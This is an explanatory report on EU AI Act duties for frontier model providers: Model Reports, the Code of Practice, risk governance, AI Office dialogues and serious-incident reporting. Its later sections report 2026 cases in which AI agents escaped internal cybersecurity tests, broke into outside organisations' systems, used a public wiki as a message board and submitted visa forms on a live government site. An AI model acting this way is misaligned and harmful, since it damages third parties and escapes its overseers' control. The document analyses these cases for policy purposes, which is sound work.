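| 1 December | Updated Model Report due if the model is still among A's most capable, with some exceptions |
| 1 June 2028 | Last day for the first regular review of the Framework |

A chooses the dates for training, external tests and launch. If A wanted to launch on 22 March instead, it would have to confirm the Framework by 8 March, and the AI Office would receive it by 15 March. A would also have much less time for evaluations, although it can start some of them before training ends.

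### Filing is not approval

General-purpose models need no licence, so the AI Office has no general duty to approve a Model Report or clear a release, and A doesn't have to wait for a reply. If A submits the report on the morning of 1 June, it can launch the model that afternoon, even if nobody at the Office has read the report. A company therefore misleads customers if it tells them the AI Office has "approved" its model because it filed a report.

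The Office can still act on what it reads. It can discuss weaknesses with A, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. But these decisions concern particular cases, and the Office's silence does not mean that it agrees with A's assessment.

If the rules required approval before release, the AI Office would need many more expert staff. When the Code came out in 2025, the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit, and said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. If the number of covered models grows as forecast, the Office may find it difficult even to read the reports promptly.

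### When A must update the report

A must update the Model Report if it has reason to believe that its justification for release no longer holds. For example, more training, new tools or more computing power during use may have made the model more capable. Customers may be using it in unexpected ways, or an incident or better testing methods may have revealed a risk that A missed.

If A deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it has to complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has to do so within a "reasonable" time. A has five business days after internal approval to give the AI Office the updated report. A changed model can therefore be in use for several days before the Office receives the report.

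Even without such a trigger, A must submit an updated report every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if A will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one for every systemic risk.

### Lighter rules for similar models

The Code reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. A model launched before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference. In either case, A must know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

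The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known differences that would materially increase the risk. A provider can disregard minor improvements that do not affect the risk.

A makes this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose that in October 2027 it launches a second model for customer service, which scores lower than the June model on hacking tests but clearly higher on biology tests. A still needs external evaluators for biological risks, but not for cyber offence. If the second model were similarly safe in every respect, A would not have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. A would still have to send the report to the AI Office, with the reasons for the comparison.

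A itself judges whether the reference model is safe, and the AI Office only needs to have received that model's report. If A was too optimistic about the June model, the same mistake could carry over to later models. If the June model no longer counts as a safe reference, A has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires A to decide who manages systemic risk. Its Framework must describe how it divides four responsibilities:

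| Responsibility | Arrangement that the Code accepts |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, checks how the company manages risk |
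| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar person tells the board whether the system works |

If A follows the arrangement in the table, it is presumed to have met this part of the Code. It can organise this differently if it still defines responsibilities clearly at every relevant level. The main purpose is to separate the people who assess risks from those who benefit from a quick release. For example, A's head of research can own the risks of the June model but cannot also be the executive who monitors how well A manages them.

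The Code does not define a suitable independent body or specify how much outside assurance a company needs. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It focuses on how responsibilities are divided because that most needs clarification. It analyses the rules' wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

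Commitment 8 also requires A to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer with no computing budget, for example, could not repeat a disputed test. A must also promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this would be anonymous surveys in which employees report that they feel able to raise concerns.

### How published frameworks compare with the Code

Several companies had public safety frameworks before the Code existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 54%.

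The criteria are not those of the Code, but several findings concern the same subjects:

| What the Code requires or accepts | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks | All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used vague terms such as "severe" |
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Most scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks |
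| Safeguards against loss of control, if needed to make the risk acceptable | Companies mostly described research plans |
| An executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products | The median score for a dedicated risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% |
| Internal audit or an equivalent | Seven companies scored 0% |
| A log explaining each change to the Framework | Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation |

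These scores do not show that the companies are breaking the Code, because the study covers public documents from before enforcement began, and the unredacted Frameworks at the AI Office may contain more. The study also assesses written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a regulator could not tell from most of these documents when a company would stop a release.

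Some newer frameworks follow the Code more closely. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework has risk tiers for all four specified risks, and sections on model reporting, responsibility and regular reviews.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may still differ from the Code's. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Code also covers risks to fundamental rights and to society, which can build up without any such incident. The risk that a model slowly distorts public debate in several countries might therefore meet the Code's definition but not OpenAI's. Blockport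 also reports that OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update its Model Reports, whereas the Code requires an update unless an exception applies.

The Code leaves companies considerable room to differ. Its third draft had sixteen safety and security commitments, and the final version has ten. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the sixteen draft commitments with what leading companies were already doing. In *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for general purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final version gives less detail on what a framework should contain and criticises the resulting lack of clarity.

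### Should companies define acceptable risk themselves?

Under the Code, a provider chooses its own risk tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable in each, and judges whether its model meets the criteria. The AI Office can question these choices, but it has no common limit to measure them against. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions while each follows its own Framework.

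In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies present value judgements as technical ones. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This can overstate the model's abilities, but it avoids missing a dangerous ability. OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. Martino Lena considers such choices defensible, but wants companies to disclose them as choices so that regulators can contest them.

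The main argument against fixed limits is that nobody yet knows how to set them well. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical risk limits, whereas AI companies usually do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Those industries learned much of what they know from decades of accidents. For AI, a limit such as "less than a one in a million chance of a catastrophe per year" would mean little if the company could not estimate the probability to within a factor of a thousand. A limit based on today's tests could also become outdated within months, or encourage companies to optimise their models for the tests. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) calls for rules that can adapt as the technology changes, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping its discretion.

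Martino Lena also thinks fixed standards may be the wrong goal. Lena proposes that the AI Office instead keep a public list of the points at which companies have to make value judgements. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then see, for example, that four companies treat a refusal as evidence of capability and one does not, and ask the fifth to explain.

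This seems a better next step than a single numerical limit. It would make an unusually lenient choice easier to spot, though it would not stop a company from accepting too much risk. The AI Office can already object to vague criteria, because the current Code requires tiers to be measurable. If A's highest tier is "severe cyber risk" with no test or threshold, A has not met that requirement.

### Providers that have not signed the Code

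A company that hasn't signed the Code can use other appropriate methods to comply with Article 55. It still has to evaluate and secure its model, reduce systemic risks, and be able to show the Commission that its methods are adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences.

Suppose company D has not signed the Code and uses a safety procedure it developed for its American business. It does not have to call its documents a Framework and a Model Report, and the Code's filing dates do not bind it. If D has no external evaluators, it can try to show that its internal tests are equally reliable. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

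## Informal dialogue with the AI Office and how it sets expectations

Much of what A files with the AI Office depends on judgements such as how large a safety margin to apply or whether a test was hard enough. The Office discusses these questions with individual providers in informal exchanges, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It also sets expectations for all providers through guidelines, templates and other documents that differ widely in legal weight.

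### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office has held informal dialogues since August 2025 with companies that develop the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's help site, the dialogues are meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, and are "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. In the first year the Office had few other options, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. The Commission still planned to continue the dialogues after 2 August 2026 and, if anything, to intensify them. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

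The Commission's answer names no participants and gives no agendas, but its 2025 guidelines encourage providers to cooperate informally while they are still training a model. Suppose A shows the Office its draft Framework in early March 2027, including the rule that a model enters tier 2 for cyber offence if it breaks into two of ten test networks. The Office might object that the networks are too easy to defend against a weak attacker and too few to give a reliable result. A could then build a better test before the external evaluators start on 12 April. If the Office noticed the problem only when it read the Model Report on 1 June, the model would already be on sale.

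An informal conversation with the AI Office, like a filing, does not amount to approval. It is also separate from the "structured dialogue" that can be part of formal proceedings.

In the guidelines, the Commission promised some patience during the first year. Companies that expected difficulties were to tell the Office how and when they would comply. The Commission also promised particular consideration to companies that had never launched a model with systemic risk, and said it would take into account that outside evaluators used inconsistent methods.

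Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach before August 2026 was "very cooperative". On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler concludes that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that acts as a representative for providers and so benefits if companies believe they need one.

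Officials were less content with the companies. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The complaint also covered the summary of training data, which the Act already required. The two accounts are compatible, because a regulator can be cooperative while the largest companies hold back, especially if it can't yet penalise them.

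### What each kind of guidance binds

The written guidance ranges from a compulsory form to studies that commit nobody:

| Document | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Template for the public summary of training content | All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones |
| Commission guidelines | Not providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| Code of Practice | Nobody by law, though signatories undertake to follow it |
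| Model Documentation Form, part of the Code | Nobody; signatories can use it to record information about a model |
| Answers from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk | Nobody |
| Studies that outside experts write for the Commission | Nobody |

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers to follow the Commission's template when they publish a summary of their training data, as Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains. A provider that uses its own format risks breaching the Act, however informative its summary is.

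A provider has more freedom with the guidelines. It can adopt a different reading of the law and, if the Commission acts against it, ask the EU courts to decide, though few companies will want to be the test case. The guidelines also restrain the Commission to some extent. The Court of Justice has held in competition cases that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without good reason.

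Under the guidelines, providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards are ready. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission could also approve it through an implementing act, which would give it general validity within the EU.

Service Desk answers are most useful on settled questions. On AI agents, which are less settled, the European Commission says only that the Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks if necessary. The same answer mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The tender probably gives providers a better idea of what the Office will ask about next.

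Commissioned studies can provide similar clues. The October 2026 study on risk responsibility shows which questions about Commitment 8 the Office might raise, so A would be wise to have answers, although ignoring the study's checklist is not itself a breach.

The Office also explains its expectations in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories that it chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses apply when a provider considers proceeding because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. A's Framework might, for instance, allow it to release a tier 2 model with weaker safeguards if a rival has done so. The Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional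 circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

That statement is not law, and a court could disagree with it. But if A relied on the clause routinely, it could hardly claim surprise if the Office objected. The Office also explained at the meeting how providers can use data on real-world use to check their risk assessments, and what they must tell rights holders about the crawlers that collect training data.

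### Who signed the Code and what signing changes

A company joins the Code when a senior executive signs a form and sends it to the Commission. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference.

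Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign at all. Euronews reported that Meta believes the Code holds back innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong approach to AI. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also not among the signatories.

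For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that has the Framework, external tests and reports described in the Code does not have to prove from scratch that this approach satisfies Article 55. Meta, which rejected the Code, has to explain how its own measures satisfy the article. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which would still compare Meta's measures with those in the Code.

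Signing can also affect fines, because the Commission may count commitments a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor. A signature alone would not earn a reduction, and the guidelines do not specify how large one might be. If new signatories cannot implement some measures immediately, such as the more demanding security ones, the Office will assume they are acting in good faith and help them catch up.

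These advantages have led to a dispute about how voluntary the Code is. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The accusation seems overstated, because Meta, an American company, declined to sign and kept the right to sell its models in Europe. But a company that declines faces more paperwork and probably more questions from the Office.

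### How the EU obtained access to Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in almost all systems. It gave access only to selected organisations, mostly American, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc's cybersecurity* noted that this group, called Project Glasswing, included no EU-based bodies. The British AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was able to examine the model directly.

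OpenAI made use of the contrast with Anthropic by offering the Commission access to a new cyber-capable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission with the offer. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed it at a briefing. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported from the same briefing that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching that stage. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier did not answer directly.

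Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. The company declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing that the Office had held discussions with Anthropic and that its own analysis showed Mythos had significant capabilities. The discussions had not yet led to access to the model. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model.

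Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to the model. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing.

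Carrying out the agreement took three more months. Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides first had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure. This was a reasonable concern, since anyone who stole access could use the model for attacks. Within days of Anthropic's June release of Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export-control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The directive may have held up the talks, but it can explain only part of the delay, because Anthropic restored its models on 1 July.

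On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had released this version to selected partners three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it got within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

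Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear which safeguards were active in the version ENISA received, and the results would be hard to interpret without knowing this.

### What the law could have required

Until 2 August, both companies' cooperation was voluntary. The Commission could ask for a model but had no enforcement power to demand it. The Code also did not require Anthropic, as a signatory, to let a public body test the model.

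Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model under Article 92 and evaluate it or have others do so. A provider that refuses can be fined (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In May, Regnier had said that the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos after the powers took effect, if needed. In September, Regnier instead credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not said whether the threat of a formal demand helped.

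Article 92 would have been an imperfect substitute for the agreement because it is a tool for supervision, whereas Project Glasswing exists to help defenders repair their own systems. The Act gives ENISA no right to use a company's model for that purpose. The Commission may also have lacked the power to demand access to Mythos while only selected partners had it, since most of the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. Supplying the model to a few European companies under contract might count as placing it on the market, but the Commission has not published a view on the case.

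The results may also be of limited use for enforcement, because ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not supervise model providers under the Act. If it found, for example, that Mythos could defeat A's defences, it could warn A and inform the Commission, but only the Commission could order Anthropic to reduce the risk. The Next Web notes that it is unclear what would happen if the tests revealed a serious problem.

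### Does the informal method work?

Dialogue suits a field in which the models and the tests change every few months. A formal decision on how many networks company A should use in its hacking test might arrive after A had replaced the model. Dialogue also lets the Office learn how a company works before writing rules or opening a case, and lets the company correct a weak test without admitting a breach. The Office is also small, and it can discuss a draft with a provider much faster than it can build a case that a court would uphold.

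Informal dialogue works less well when a company does not want to share something, as the reluctance of large providers in March and the long wait for Mythos both suggest. OpenAI's quick cooperation is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the company had a commercial reason to look more open than its rival. Access that depends on such motives may not be available for the next model.

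Outsiders can see very little of the dialogues. The Commission has to protect trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and companies would probably say less if they expected publication. But the secrecy also covers the Office's interpretation of the law. If the Office tells one company that five test networks are enough and tells a competitor to use twenty, the companies may not find out about the difference, and researchers cannot challenge either answer. The Office could publish its general conclusions without naming companies, much as the Taskforce discussion of marginal-risk clauses became public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office has started to brief the Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil-society members, on its enforcement work.

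Smaller companies have a further disadvantage. A large provider can send lawyers and engineers to Brussels to test its reading of the rules informally with the Office. According to Cornelißen, who cites Agence Europe, the Office sent formal requests in August to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not yet in informal contact with it. A small company may therefore first hear from the Office through a formal request, and a misleading answer can bring a fine. Size is not the only reason some providers lack informal contact, since the Office has invited all providers to get in touch and some small ones were more open than the largest. Still, a company with ten employees is less likely to know that it should contact the Office.

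The Office could also grow too close to the companies it supervises. It relies on them for much of its knowledge about the newest models, and The Decoder describes EU regulators as dependent on companies that volunteer access. The Mythos agreement adds a conflict of interest. If ENISA comes to depend on Anthropic's model to protect European networks, the Commission may hesitate to restrict the model or fine the company.

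So far there is little sign of such hesitation. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had just given ENISA their models. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

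## Reporting serious incidents with advanced models

The documents A files before launch describe what its model might do. If a serious incident occurs, Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about it and possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

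The definition of a serious incident is elsewhere in the Act, and the reporting deadlines are in the Code of Practice, not in Article 55. During 2026, several AI models got into the computers of outside organisations while their developers were testing the models. Lawyers still disagree about whether the developers had to report these cases.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

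- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a doctor relies on a wrong dose from a chatbot and a patient dies, the doctor's part in the death does not exclude the incident. But the harm must occur. If an engineer stops an agent running on A's model just before it shuts down a power station, the definition does not cover the near miss.

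The definition also leaves out cyberattacks as such, although cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines are not binding.

In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents with high-risk systems, which have their own reporting rules in Article 73. The draft expressly excludes model providers' reporting duty under Article 55.

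### Deadlines and contents of the reports

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, summarises the deadlines:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters to the outside | 5 days |
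| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement in an incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough for a report, even without proof. If an incident causes several kinds of harm, the first report is due by the earliest deadline.

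The provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Suppose A learns on 1 September 2027 that criminals have used its model to break into a logistics company. The first report is due by 6 September. If A files it that day, the first update is due by 4 October. If A resolves the incident on 15 October, the final report is due by 14 December.

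On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Its fields follow the Code:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and the victims or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
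6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any related patterns from monitoring the model after launch, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only the first seven items. If a provider does not yet know something, such as the exact start date, it records the gap and fills it later. It can combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep its documentation for at least five years. act legal would have expected the template to include a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

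The rule on when the deadline starts gives more time to companies that monitor their models badly, because they learn of incidents later. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters writes that OpenAI's monitoring missed the behaviour behind the most serious incident of 2026, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. The Code partly offsets this drawback by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in media reports and research papers, and to help users and other companies report them.

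These deadlines apply only to the Code's signatories. A company that refused to sign, such as Meta, must report "without undue delay" and judge for itself what that means. The Commission would probably compare the company's timing with the Code's deadlines, but it could not treat a report made on the sixth day after a cyberattack as automatically late.

### Why a report is not an admission of fault

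The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A provider can follow every rule and still have an incident, for instance if a skilled criminal gets around safeguards that had withstood serious testing. act legal compares the approach with the EU's data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty.

There is also a practical reason not to treat a report as a confession. The information that explains an incident is often scattered across companies and kept only briefly. One company may have the model's logs while another has the affected server's records, and either may overwrite them within weeks. If a report counted as a confession, a company's lawyers would advise it to finish its own investigation before reporting, and records could be lost in the meantime.

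In Australia, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, but waited a month before telling the government. It then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

But the principle does not give the provider immunity. If A writes in its root cause analysis that it skipped a planned security test, the AI Office can ask about the test and open a case. For this reason, act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. A cautious company may describe the incident as narrowly as it can, or decide it was not serious. The second choice is risky because failing to report a serious incident itself breaches Article 55.

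### Four incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI models left an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. An article carried by Euronext cites officials as saying that OpenAI informed the Commission before going public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

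Officials said at the time that they would consider whether a more formal follow-up was necessary. In October the Office sent OpenAI a formal request for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

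OpenAI agents used the DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed publicly on 5 September. Two days later, according to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks, according to The Next Web. Regnier added that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

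Euractiv contradicted this account on 18 September, writing that OpenAI had not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum. This appears to be the same case. The Commission may have confirmed having a report from OpenAI without making clear which incident it covered. Neither the reports nor a list of them is public, so outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction.

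On 11 September, independent researchers disclosed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

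On the known facts, Euractiv goes too far in presenting this as a failure to report as the rules require. If OpenAI's description is right, nobody suffered any of the harms in Article 3(49). Even an attempted break-in would be a near miss unless it caused damage. Euractiv more convincingly infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident seems to be the most serious of the company's known incidents.

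In late July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Like OpenAI, it had briefed the Commission before going public, and officials expected it to send more information. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report. The Commission later sent it a request for information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the company's changes to its safety practices (Uuk summarises the questions in November).

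The Hugging Face, RubyGems and Anthropic incidents all happened before the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that still had not reported an incident after that date would be in a weaker position, because its breach would have continued into the period when the Commission could impose fines.

Members of the Scientific Panel told Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test run by an outside lab. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

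### Was the harm serious enough?

OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident only if it met the legal definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because it did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

The last two points are debatable. An intruder that reads personal data can cause a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed none. The victim's costs for investigating and repairing its servers might count as harm to property, but the Act does not say whether "property" includes data and working computers, or how large a loss must be to qualify.

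For signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the Code gives a clearer answer, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including" cyberattacks. The wording is not limited to attacks on the provider, such as the theft of its model, although it could be read that way. An attack that a model carries out itself is at least as closely connected with the model's risks.

The Code cannot widen the legal definition for companies that have not signed it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Meta's Muse Spark also broke into an outside system during an evaluation. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could argue that only the Act's definition applies to it.

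American laws have a similar gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not reach the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. From 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

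### Does the exemption for testing apply?

A serious incident that occurs before a model reaches the market may fall outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before that point.

Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls under this exemption. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model internally, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a laboratory has no duty to report anything an unreleased model does. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it would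 be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

The Commission takes a middle position. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

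The comparison fits the purpose of the exemption, which lets developers experiment without regulatory paperwork because an in-house experiment endangers nobody else. That reason no longer applies once a model escapes. But Article 2(8) does not say that an effect on the market ends the exemption. Scannell argues that the law "never envisaged" such escapes, and a court might agree and leave legislators to fill the gap.

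The same paragraph contains an exception that might help the Commission: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, so an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The exception fits better if a developer gives a test agent access to live websites. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real US State Department website when the practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them. Even if the exception applied to such a test, the episode would probably not be serious enough to report.

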